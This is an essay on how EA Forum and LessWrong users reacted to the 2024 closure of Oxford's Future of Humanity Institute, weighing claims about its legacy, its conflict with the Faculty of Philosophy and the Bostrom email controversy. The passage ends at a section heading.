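# How effective altruists and LessWrong users reacted to the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024

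## What closed in April 2024, and how did the two forums learn of it?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics. They worked mainly on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential, and increasingly on advanced AI as a source of that risk. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty) housed the institute and controlled its hiring and contracts.

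Much of the public discussion of the closure took place on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. LessWrong is for discussing rationality and AI risk. Users of both sites regarded FHI, with some reason, as part of their origin.

LessWrong's link to FHI is the group blog Overcoming Bias. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the Final Report that FHI released with the news of its closure, lists the blog, begun in November 2006, among the institute's early outreach projects. The online *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* credits the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate, with starting it with the institute's support. Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, are all on an early list of contributors.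 LessWrong grew out of the blog in February 2009, with FHI as a sponsor, and Overcoming Bias later became Hanson's personal site. LessWrong's debt is to Overcoming Bias and the people who met there, since FHI contributed little to LessWrong directly after the launch.

FHI was connected to effective altruism through Toby Ord, a senior researcher at the institute who co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective causes. In its last years FHI also shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Several people who wrote about the closure on the EA Forum had worked at FHI.

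### From a three-year project to closure

FHI started with three years of funding. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of it paid for Bostrom's group, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in his history for Asterisk magazine, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. For the first few years Bostrom had three salaried researchers. They spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because an EU grant funded that work.

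FHI grew after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which became a bestseller, in 2014. He had begun writing a book about existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. The sums Sandberg lists for FHI's main funders up to 2016 total only about £4.2 million. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the Faculty's history, and FHI never spent a large part of it.

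FHI used this money to set up a team on AI governance in 2017 and, in 2018, a two-year programme for young researchers and a scholarship scheme for doctoral students. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, not counting interns and visitors, and its offices were so full that research meetings were standing room only.

Then the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. Sandberg dates the freeze to 2020 and Ough to late 2020. Ough adds that negotiation occasionally eased the hiring freeze. In 2021 the governance team, by then FHI's largest, left the university to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By June 2022 the institute's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In 2023 Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email from 1996 and his apology for it. The university told him in August that it did not consider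 him a racist, and he returned to his duties. Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, told Ough that he learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and said that FHI was closing and he would have to return his computer. The public found out in mid-April.

### What FHI and Oxford announced

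Ord posted the institute's farewell on its website after a gathering in an Oxford pub that staff called FHI's wake. Most of the four-paragraph notice concerns the ideas and fields that FHI helped to start. In one paragraph, the institute described "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty, followed by the freeze, the decision on contracts and the date of closure.

In the notice, FHI complained about the Faculty's actions but gave no reason why the Faculty might have taken them, and did not mention Bostrom's suspension. It also left out its own conduct, although in the Final Report, linked from the same page, Sandberg conceded that FHI had neglected university politics. The notice names the Faculty as the body behind the freeze and the contracts, but does not name the body that ordered the closure.

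Oxford issued two short, nearly identical statements. Daily Nous, a blog about the philosophy profession, obtained the first. In it, the university spoke of a "difficult decision", thanked the research team and said it expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue working in the field. The long-standing LessWrong writer gwern copied it into the LessWrong thread and called it a "non-statement". The student newspaper Cherwell received the other for its report, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

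In the second text, Oxford presents the closure as a result of routine governance, saying that it regularly considers "the best structures" for its research and decided to close FHI after doing so. The Oxford Times printed the text in its report on the closure. When Ough later sent the university detailed questions for Asterisk, it replied with the same text.

Neither text mentions the freeze or the contracts. The first names the university as the decision-maker and places FHI in the Faculty, while the version for Asterisk omits the Faculty. Neither gives a reason specific to FHI. The closest available reason is second-hand, from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted him. A reader who had only these announcements in April 2024 could learn FHI's claim that the Faculty had constrained it for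 more than three years, but not the reasons for it.

### How the news spread

Before the official date, one EA Forum user inferred from Bostrom's website that FHI had closed. In a quick take, the forum's format for short informal posts, the user quoted a new passage from the site that described FHI in the past tense, as having "basically served out its purpose", and asked whether anyone in Oxford could confirm the closure. The post describes Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* as due on 27 March, so it was written at least three weeks before the official date.

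The thread's inference was right, and it rested almost entirely on Bostrom's choice of tense. The other clues were weaker. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, had removed FHI from its website footer in February 2023, but the same edit removed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), another Oxford institute, which stayed open until 2025. Someone else observed that the news and publications on FHI's site stopped in 2021, but the list of key papers FHI left behind includes work from 2022 and 2023, so its researchers had continued working after the site stopped being updated.

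Confirmation came on 17 April, the day after the closure. The user harfe posted a one-line quick take on the EA Forum with a link to the farewell notice. gwern posted the same link on LessWrong, where a stored copy of the site's listing shows 176 karma (the score from readers' votes) and 22 comments. The largest thread was under Pablo Stafforini's EA Forum post *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), with 224 karma and 89 comments in stored copies. Stafforini linked the Final Report and excerpted its passages on what FHI did well, where it failed and how one might start another such institute, so his readers had FHI's self-criticism from the beginning, unlike those who read only the farewell notice.

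Former staff, including Carrick Flynn, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Owen Cotton-Barratt, soon joined that thread. Among the outsiders, the philosopher Richard Chappell was shocked to hear of a fundraising freeze that had begun more than three years earlier. Another commenter, Arepo, had believed that FHI had an endowment that could fund it indefinitely.

A second LessWrong post, *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”* (2024), followed on 18 April. In it, Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, asked who would join or fund a successor. The post received 268 karma and 41 comments, well above the figures for the closure notice. Habryka wrote that he had expected the end "in some form or another for a year or two", having heard of the freeze in private conversations.

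### Why nobody organised a protest

Habryka had known about the closure in advance, but to the LessWrong user Algon it seemed to have come out of nowhere. Under gwern's post, Algon asked why nobody had spread the word in time for prestigious academics and institutions to object loudly, or for a sympathetic journalist to write a big article.

Habryka replied that he had known for quite a while. He thought that the university had slowly smothered FHI, that relations were already adversarial, and that outrage would probably not have helped much, though he allowed that it might have and admitted that he did not really understand the university's side. He mainly argued that a longer fight would have taken more of the time and energy of FHI's people than a rescued institute would have been worth to them. Algon then asked whether he had known the date. Habryka had not, but thought that one could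 fairly accurately have considered FHI "closed" for a few months already.

Later evidence mostly supports his view of 2024. The decision on contracts was already months old by April. Ough reports that senior staff had discussed appointing a new chief executive, moving to one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics and leaving the university, but that none of this happened. They had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor privately for more autonomy, and by their own account Oxford took it badly. Any campaign would have needed Bostrom, who told Ough that the end came as a relief and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

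A protest might still have worked in 2020 or 2021, when FHI had most of its people and a large grant to spend. But Chappell's surprise suggests that even interested academics knew little of the freeze, and those who did know had reasons to keep quiet, since staff still hoped to negotiate and their contracts depended on the Faculty. Habryka explained why he would not have fought for the institute at the end, but this does not quite answer Algon's complaint that nobody outside got the chance to try.

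### What the votes measure

Much of the evidence for how "the community" reacted consists of upvoted comments. On both sites, readers can vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from users with high karma count for more, so a score of 224 does not mean that 224 people upvoted. Both sites also keep a separate agreement score for comments, so a reader can upvote a comment as worth reading and still mark it as wrong. In a stored copy, Algon's question about the protest had 7 karma and an agreement score of minus 7. Readers on balance thought it worth asking but disagreed with something in it. The scores do not show whether they disagreed with the idea of a campaign or with the claim that the news came out of nowhere.

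The votes on the most popular comments are similarly hard to interpret. Flynn's comment, which had 196 karma in the copy of Stafforini's thread, thanked FHI's operations staff, warned others against working as they had, and blamed Oxford for the institute's closure. Voters may have been responding to any of these points. Ordinary commenters also found readers' reactions unclear. After readers kept marking one of his comments with "disagree", Hamish McDoodles asked whether they objected to his claim, his framing or his silly username.

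Timing and genre also distort the scores. A comment posted in the first hours has more readers than one posted five days later, and people upvote sad news so that others will see it. Comparing the scores of different posts is almost as unreliable a way to judge how much users cared about each subject. In LessWrong's listing for April 2024, gwern's notice ranked thirteenth, far below an album of songs for April Fools' Day (575) and with about half the score of an essay on seed oil (358).

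High karma shows that a good number of engaged users wanted others to read a post or comment, and a strongly negative agreement score shows that those who voted tended to disagree with it. Neither score measures the views of users who stayed away, much less those of people who never used the forums. No one in these threads spoke for the Faculty. FHI's harshest critics were also elsewhere. Cherwell took its headline from Émile Torres, a philosopher who had called the institute's work "eugenics on steroids", and no comment near the top of Stafforini's thread expresses a view of that kind.

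## What did the forums say FHI had achieved, and does the claim hold?

Fin Moorhouse, a former FHI researcher who now works at the research organisation Forethought, wrote the most popular comment in the stored copy of Stafforini's EA Forum thread, with 199 karma. He listed fourteen ideas for which he thought FHI could claim "significant credit". He said it had also "effectively incubated" three areas of study: AI governance, the study of engineered pandemics as a global priority, and research on digital minds, including whether AI systems could have moral status. He made the last claim conditional on digital minds becoming a field at all. He concluded that FHI was "staggeringly influential; more than many realise".

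Most replies expressed thanks. MathiasKB was "awestruck" and reported using these ideas every week. Jelle Donders thought FHI had "almost singlehandedly" drawn attention to many obscure but important topics. On LessWrong, under gwern's post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a commenter looked through Oxford's other research centres for comparison. They found the Institute for Ethics in AI closest in scope, but could not think of a single idea from it that had affected their thinking. Another commenter adapted a line of Harry Potter fan fiction to suggest that in a thousand years people might remember Oxford only because FHI had been there.

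These readers judged FHI by its effect on their own thinking. Their accounts are decent evidence of its influence on the two forums, but weak evidence of who first had the ideas. Moorhouse's list is more specific, and most of it can be checked against the original papers' dates and bylines.

### Which of the ideas began at FHI

The fourteen include information hazards, which are true information that could do harm if it spread, such as a method for making a dangerous pathogen. They also include the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that at some level of technology a civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has the right kind of global coordination.

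The unilateralist's curse arises when any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody. Suppose ten laboratories have the same result, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 65%, and it rises as more laboratories are added, even if they all mean well.

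Anthropic shadow is a bias in the record of past disasters. People can only observe a history that left someone alive to observe it, so the record understates how often the worst disasters happen. In the reversal test, people who object to increasing a human trait, such as intelligence, consider whether decreasing it would be good. If they object to that too, they need a reason to think the present level is best. Without one, they probably just favour the status quo.

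Going by the works that Sandberg cites in the Final Report, ten of the fourteen ideas began at FHI. Bostrom and Ord published the reversal test in 2006, and Bostrom published on information hazards in 2011 and on the vulnerable world in 2019. The unilateralist's curse (2016) is by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg. The others are:

- moral trade, in which people with different moral views make deals that both sides think improve the world;
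- existential hope, the possibility that the future turns out much better than expected;
- an upper bound on the rate of human extinction from natural causes;
- an argument that, given how little anyone knows, an empty universe should not surprise us;
- Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services instead of one agent with goals;
- crucial considerations, meaning facts or arguments that would overturn one's priorities. For this one Sandberg cites only a talk by Bostrom.

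The other four have older or wider roots, and existential risk is the main example. Bostrom published his paper on it in 2002, three years before he founded FHI. Moorhouse partly allowed for this by noting that the term was not new and crediting Bostrom personally with using it for the loss of humanity's potential. FHI added a book and a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008, Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, and Ord's *The Precipice* in 2020. Sandberg acknowledges that others had considered human extinction earlier and credits FHI with the "systematic study and field-building", a narrower claim that the dates support.

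Longtermism, the view that safeguarding future people matters as much as safeguarding present ones, has a similar history. Sandberg traces FHI's interest in it to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which he calls a pre-FHI paper. Bostrom argued there that if the universe could support an enormous amount of value, every delay in settling it loses value, but extinction would lose far more, so reducing risk should come first. Ough also names the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome as sources of the view. Bostrom had also studied observer selection effects, the general topic behind anthropic shadow, before FHI existed. The anthropic shadow paper dates from 2010, and its first author, Milan Ćirković, was an FHI associate, not a member of staff.

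Bostrom was writing about superintelligence in 1997, and Sandberg says that FHI "formalized many discussions" that people worried about AI were already having about whether it could threaten humanity's existence. One example is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

These four are also the biggest items on the list. Most of the ideas that clearly began at FHI are tools for reasoning about the future. The claims that set the two communities' priorities came from Bostrom before he founded FHI, or from a wider circle that included FHI.

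Sandberg warns that for many topics FHI "was not the only early actor" and that outside associates often did "the lion's share" of building the field. He is less careful in a later chapter, where he lists concepts "originally invented at FHI". The list includes existential risks, astronomical waste and differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones), but his own footnotes date all three to Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2003, before FHI was founded. In its farewell notice, FHI described itself as "involved in the germination" of its ideas, which fits the evidence better. Ough is similarly cautious about a longer retrospective by Moorhouse, to which the comment links, and calls FHI's staff "at least partially responsible" for the ideas in it.

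### AI safety and AI governance

Bostrom claims on his website that FHI "helped incubate" AI safety research, and "helped" seems right. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. At its first AI conference, in January 2011, Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke and attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. FHI's researchers worked on how to confine an AI system that only answers questions, and on how to build systems that do not resist correction or interruption. But they did much of this work with others. Armstrong was the third of four authors on a 2015 paper about systems that accept correction, and the fourth was Yudkowsky, who never worked for FHI.

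Ough also names people who spent time at FHI. After leaving, Jan Leike helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Owain Evans and two of FHI's research scholars helped create a widely used test of whether models answer truthfully. Katja Grace, with Evans and others, surveyed AI researchers about when they expected human-level AI. It is reasonable to credit FHI with Evans's and Grace's projects. Leike did his best-known work after he left, so it is evidence that FHI attracted or trained able people, but not of how much difference FHI made to them.

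FHI has a stronger claim on AI governance. Moorhouse wrote that, "as far as I understand", the programme Allan Dafoe started there in 2017 was the first serious research effort on the subject. FHI's researchers had already modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*, and found that competitors have reason to cut back on safety when the winner takes everything. Dafoe's team then published a research agenda, Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities, and a proposal for a "windfall clause" to spread the gains from advanced AI widely. Sandberg says FHI was then the field's "primary institutional foothold", which seems fair given how few people worked on the subject.

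FHI had partners even in this work. Cambridge set up its own Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012, and FHI's administrator, Ó hÉigeartaigh, was its founding executive director. The best-known early report, on malicious uses of AI (2018), came from a workshop that FHI organised, but Shahar Avin of CSER and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, helped write it.

### Did FHI bring Oxford prestige, or borrow it?

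Commenters also disagreed about what FHI was worth to Oxford. In Stafforini's thread, Hamish McDoodles asked why FHI needed to manage its relationship with the university, given that it brought in prestige and money. A commenter called Rebecca was "very confused" by this, and thought that FHI got prestige from Oxford instead. McDoodles conceded the point, but another commenter, Linch, argued that most academic philosophy, even from famous universities, will be forgotten, and that FHI's work is quite plausibly an exception. Linch thought that on net FHI would have brought Oxford more prestige than it took, especially if Oxford had allowed it to thrive.

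Rebecca replied that this was about influence, which a thinker can have without prestige, and gave Andrew Tate as an example. She said people can use an idea without knowing whose it is, and a thinker can have powerful admirers who would rather not mention the name. Linch thought prestige was roughly influence that had become visible and aged a bit, as new money becomes old money. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run FHI's programme for young researchers, suggested that FHI had borrowed prestige from Oxford and would eventually repay it "with interest". He admitted the metaphor was imperfect, since FHI would not lose any prestige by repaying it.

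Arepo joined more than a week later and found the whole argument rather in-group. Arepo wrote that Moorhouse's list would look very short to an ordinary philosophy faculty, given that the department had run for nearly two decades. Linch answered that Bostrom "literally gives and receives feedback from kings". Arepo could find only an event that both Bostrom and the Swedish king had attended, and Linch responded by pointing to the acknowledgements in *Superintelligence*. Arepo took no strong view on whether Oxford had acted reasonably, and Linch agreed that this was unclear.

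Arepo's objection fails if it is about how much FHI produced. Moorhouse was listing ideas, not publications, and Sandberg counts 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters between November 2005 and July 2007 alone, though he concedes that a fair amount of this work may have served grants more than FHI's own aims. The objection is stronger as a point about prestige among philosophers. Of the ten ideas that began at FHI, two appeared in *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral philosophy. FHI published existential hope and Drexler's AI services as its own reports, and the argument about the empty universe came out as a preprint. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

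The case studies that the University of Oxford submitted to national research assessments are better evidence than anything the commenters cited. British universities periodically undergo these assessments, which affect their public funding, and submit case studies of their research's effects outside academia. In 2014, two of Oxford's seven philosophy case studies concerned existential risk and Bostrom's argument that we may live in a computer simulation. A third concerned Ord's charity, Giving What We Can. For the 2021 assessment, Oxford submitted a philosophy case study titled *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, about *Superintelligence* and related work at FHI. It cites sales of more than 250,000 copies of the book and new policy on AI, and names Bostrom, Dafoe, Drexler, Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt, Evans and others.

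Oxford did gain something from FHI's influence, and it knew this, because it reported that influence in its case studies. The 2021 case covers research up to the end of December 2020, by which time the freeze had begun. Rebecca's distinction still holds, because these case studies measure effects on the world and not the esteem of other philosophers. Cotton-Barratt's account fits best, since by 2021 FHI had given back some of what it had borrowed from Oxford. Linch's stronger claim depends on how FHI would have done if Oxford had let it grow, which nobody can check.

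### The objection that FHI had turned to advocacy

One commenter under harfe's quick take, *FHI has shut down yesterday*, sympathised with Oxford, writing that the line between scientific inquiry and "activistic 'research'" had become blurry at FHI by the end. The commenter's example was a proposal for a new UK institute for biological security, which they did not think belonged in an academic institution "even if I agree with the conclusion". Someone replied that Oxford was very unlikely to have minded such a proposal in the middle of a pandemic, and that social scientists recommend policies all the time, many of them far more controversial.

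The critic had a point about FHI's character, since Sandberg himself says its approach favoured "a form of advocacy once important insights came about". But the objection is a weak explanation of Oxford's decision, because it would be odd for the university to close FHI for the kind of work it had claimed credit for. The Oxford Martin School, which gave FHI its first funding, pressed its researchers to show how their work could change the world. In the 2014 assessment, the university classed the impact of its existential risk case, *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, as "Political" and pointed to Bostrom's advice to government departments.

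The press was harsher than anyone on the forums. On 28 April the Guardian published Andrew Anthony's *‘Eugenics on steroids’* (2024), with a headline that called FHI's legacy "toxic and contested". Torres and other critics had already taken Bostrom's 1996 email and his apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism. Moorhouse's list does not answer this charge about motives. His comment includes only the reversal test from FHI's work on human enhancement and omits, for example, a 2014 paper Bostrom co-wrote on selecting embryos for cognitive ability.

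### Grief, and the view that FHI had done its work

Many of those who praised FHI were sad that it had closed, but some also thought it was no longer needed. The mathematician Olle Häggström was mainly sad. In a blog post of 19 April 2024, he called FHI "truly pioneering" and said its questions had been on his mind almost constantly for more than a decade. He first put "RIP" in the headline, but took it out because he did not want FHI's people and ideas to rest. He hoped they would carry on at the institutes FHI had helped to inspire. He named four, one of which, GPI, has since closed too.

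Bostrom took the cooler view that FHI had served its purpose because there was now "a much broader base of support" for work of its kind. Flynn, who grieved much more openly, agreed, saying of the mission, "It is safe now." But Bostrom did not think the work itself was finished. By April his website listed him as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and a commenter found that a company of that name had been registered in August 2023. Macrostrategy, the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future, was one of FHI's central subjects.

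Sandberg disagreed with Bostrom about the timing. He wrote in his personal essay *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that FHI "did close before its time", and he said in the Final Report that it could have achieved far more. He was consoled that it had not become "pointlessly self-perpetuating". A friend had suggested that perhaps every organisation should close after 20 years and start again only if it is still useful.

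He also claimed less for FHI than its admirers did. Often, he wrote, the researchers had broken their tools on the rock and "just marked a likely mining spot". He thought FHI's shared model of the future may have needed more constant challenge, and that nobody could yet say what the institute had been worth. But he also thought people overlooked its value as a meeting place, which a list of papers wouldn't show.

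Ord's view, in Ough's report of his eulogy at the pub, was somewhere between the two. He said that FHI's offspring were alive and well, and that perhaps nothing would replace the particular kind of organisation it had been, but maybe that was okay.

The papers behind Moorhouse's list fit either view. The newest of the ten ideas that began at FHI date from 2019, so the institute may have been running out of ideas, or the freeze may have prevented new ones. The work on digital minds is harder to reconcile with Bostrom's view, because FHI was still developing a new subject in the years when it could barely hire. Carl Shulman and Bostrom published on the subject in 2021, and in 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long (who had led FHI's programme on digital minds) and others proposed a way to assess AI systems for consciousness.

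## Did Oxford destroy FHI, or did FHI mismanage the relationship?

The freeze left FHI little room to develop new subjects such as digital minds, and former staff disagreed in public about who had caused it. Carrick Flynn and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had both spent years dealing with the Faculty on FHI's behalf, gave the two fullest accounts in Stafforini's EA Forum thread. Flynn blamed Oxford, while Ó hÉigeartaigh thought Bostrom's handling of the Faculty was probably the largest single cause.

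### Flynn's case against Oxford

Flynn wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it" after "a years-long struggle". He had a law degree from Yale when he came to FHI as a volunteer, started on the lowest-level office tasks, and stayed for three and a half years.

His main evidence is the story behind a joke in the Final Report. One of FHI's administrators had invented a unit of paperwork, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. Flynn said the number wasn't exaggerated, because he had dealt with those emails himself. A funder had awarded FHI a small grant and the university had accepted it, but he needed 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. At five minutes an email, that is about 26 hours of work.

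He also vouched for Bostrom's remark in the Final Report that Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, had worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time.

Oxford's rules affected the research too. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI during the first wave, told Ough that he had wanted to expand it to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

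These cases are good evidence that Oxford was slow and rigid and that this hurt FHI, but weaker evidence that anyone meant to harm it. Flynn does not say what the 308 emails were about, or how many another research group would have needed for a similar grant. All the former staff Ough interviewed believed that the university had designed the freeze and other late measures to throttle their work, but none of them was present when the university made those decisions.

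### Ó hÉigeartaigh's case against FHI's management

In the same thread, Hamish McDoodles wondered whether Oxford had feared for its reputation, whether other philosophers were jealous, or whether the cause was "garden variety incompetence". Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the last phrase to Bostrom's management of the relationship. He later explained that the discussion had frustrated him because it allowed for fault only on the university's side. He said he would have worded his comment differently elsewhere, but he stood by the claim.

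When Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived in 2011, FHI's staff regarded the Faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who thwarted everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh went to meet him, and the two then talked monthly about FHI's plans and how to carry them out. Nearly everything turned out to be possible, though sometimes FHI had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell someone who needed to know. Its failure to do so had been causing the administrator a lot of extra work. After that, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. One Easter Monday he sorted out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

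Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that FHI should have been more selective about what it fought over. He thought Bostrom was right to protect the institute's intellectual independence, even when this had serious downsides, but that FHI could usually have followed its host's procedures and got on with its staff without threatening that independence. By his account, Bostrom was stubborn about a huge range of things, "from expensive cups to fonts", and FHI treated many of them as battles to win against the Faculty. This used up time and goodwill on both sides, so FHI had less of either when something important came up.

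Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought Oxford's administration had behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect from an institution of its age and size. He added that Bostrom had chosen to work there and had benefited from its reputation. Ó hÉigeartaigh compared the later years of the relationship to a failing marriage, in which each side sees whatever the other does in the worst light.

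His account is weaker evidence because his four years at FHI came before it received its largest grants and reached its full size. He expected that relations had later become too bad for friendly meetings to mend, although he was still working with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022. The administrator's story therefore shows that FHI could repair the relationship when the institute was small, but not that the same approach would have prevented the freeze.

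### Overwork, and a partial truce

Both men thought FHI's culture of heroic overwork had done harm. Flynn credited the operations staff with keeping FHI alive until its ideas had spread, but he had mixed feelings about venerating them because their sacrifices later had "terrible consequences" for their health, families and sometimes careers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed strongly, and said this culture was one of the reasons he left. He wrote that FHI praised people for working absurdly long hours when it should have fixed what made them necessary. Bostrom's tribute to the "heroic efforts" of his administrators in the Final Report is an example of the kind of praise he criticized. Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the Faculty was the only source of the administrative load. The long hours probably also hid the problem, since neither Bostrom nor the Faculty had much reason to change a process while someone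 would stay up all night to make it work.

Flynn still divided the blame differently, but he said he gave weight to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view even where it conflicted with his own experience. He credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with careful and difficult work on relations with the Faculty. Flynn said that doing this work himself had been like standing between "a belt grinder and another bigger belt grinder", which suggests that he felt pressure from both FHI and the Faculty.

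Oliver Habryka had defended Bostrom's choices as necessary for independence. After reading Ó hÉigeartaigh's replies and talking privately to other people from FHI, he wrote that he had more sympathy with the worry that people were rewriting history and turning the university into a "boogeyman". On this view, a lack of "empathy and practicality" towards the university had hurt both institutions, and people should be very wary of remembering the story as purely one-sided. Habryka still thought Oxford had done some things that seemed unreasonable.

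### What the Final Report and Ough's interviews add

The Final Report supports both accounts. Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In his chapter on failures, he writes that FHI neglected university politics and several times made serious missteps when communicating with other parts of the university, because it misjudged how they would take the message. He also thinks it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal early structure as it grew. Because Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 until the end and plainly loved it, his admissions of its failures are better evidence than his complaint about the Faculty.

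Ough found only minor misconduct. The university reproved staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty paid the monthly charges. A lapse like this would not be reason enough to close an institute, but each one made work for someone in the Faculty, as FHI's neglect of procedure had in 2011, and by the late 2010s many more people at FHI could commit them.

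Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse when Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. The timing supports their account, but FHI also received its largest grant and started two programmes for young researchers that year, which would have strained relations under any chair.

In 2019, FHI's staff held a brainstorming session on threats to the institute's existence, a veteran of FHI told Ough (2025) for *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who work on preventing catastrophes. They collected ideas in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some version of "administrative headwinds", and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Someone also warned that too much of FHI's work ended up in private documents that nobody else read. The brainstorming document seems to have gone unread outside the group too. Bostrom,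 who wishes he had closed FHI in 2019 or 2020, said that the Faculty was by then adding rules and procedures "to throw sand into the gears". Both recollections place the breakdown before the freeze, or at the latest around the time it began.

FHI then made things worse by asking Open Philanthropy to lobby the vice-chancellor. The Faculty already found FHI difficult, and going over its head was unlikely to win it over.

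In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He showed it to Ough, who describes its tone as gentle. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and had hurt the institute by putting his own research before its relationship with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and said it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

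The letter adds to Ó hÉigeartaigh's account because Cotton-Barratt had run a large programme during the years of growth and made much the same criticism almost three years before there was a closure to explain. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, later made the criticism more harshly. She told Ough that Bostrom's "autocratic leadership" had overridden signs that something was wrong, and that his stubbornness was a virtue in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute in a political environment. Cremer also thinks that much of FHI's research was poor, so she is not a neutral witness, but people who admired the research agree with her on this point.

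Flynn is right about who ended FHI, since the Faculty imposed the freeze and let the contracts lapse. Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that FHI had damaged the relationship for years, and several colleagues with different loyalties support him. His stronger claim, that this was the largest single cause, is plausible but unproven. All these witnesses come from FHI, so they can describe its faults in detail but can only guess how much those faults influenced the Faculty.

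### The 1996 email

People who knew FHI mainly from the news might suspect that Oxford closed it because of Bostrom's racist email. He sent it in 1996, aged 23, to a mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and lifespans. In a discussion about offensive ways of speaking, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, added that he believed this, and used a racial slur in describing how most people would hear the statement. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

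In January 2023 Bostrom heard that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material, and published the email himself with a new apology dated 9 January. Ough says that Sandberg posted it to Twitter the same day, but an EA Forum post, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"*, dates Sandberg's link to 11 January. Bostrom repudiated the email as "disgusting". He attributed some differences in cognitive capacity to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care, and said that whether genes also contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology.

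The university announced that it and the Faculty were investigating. In the same statement, quoted by The College Fix, a US news site about higher education, it condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible". While he was suspended, Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. His staff asked the university to clarify the institute's future, but the university refused to discuss it with them because this was a matter for the director.

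The investigation ended on 10 August 2023 and cleared Bostrom. The university also accepted his apology as sincere, according to the extract that Bostrom (2023) added to it. He later asked whether the email had played any part in the decision to close FHI, and told Ough that the university said it had not.

The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. The 2022 collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which embarrassed effective altruists whose causes he had promised to fund, also came too late to have caused it. It is harder to tell whether the email influenced the decision on contracts in late 2023. Oxford's denial is weak evidence, because after clearing Bostrom it could hardly have cited the email as a reason. But whatever anyone's motives, the suspension did harm FHI, because for months the university would discuss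 the institute's future only with Bostrom, whom it had forbidden to work there.

### Growth and money

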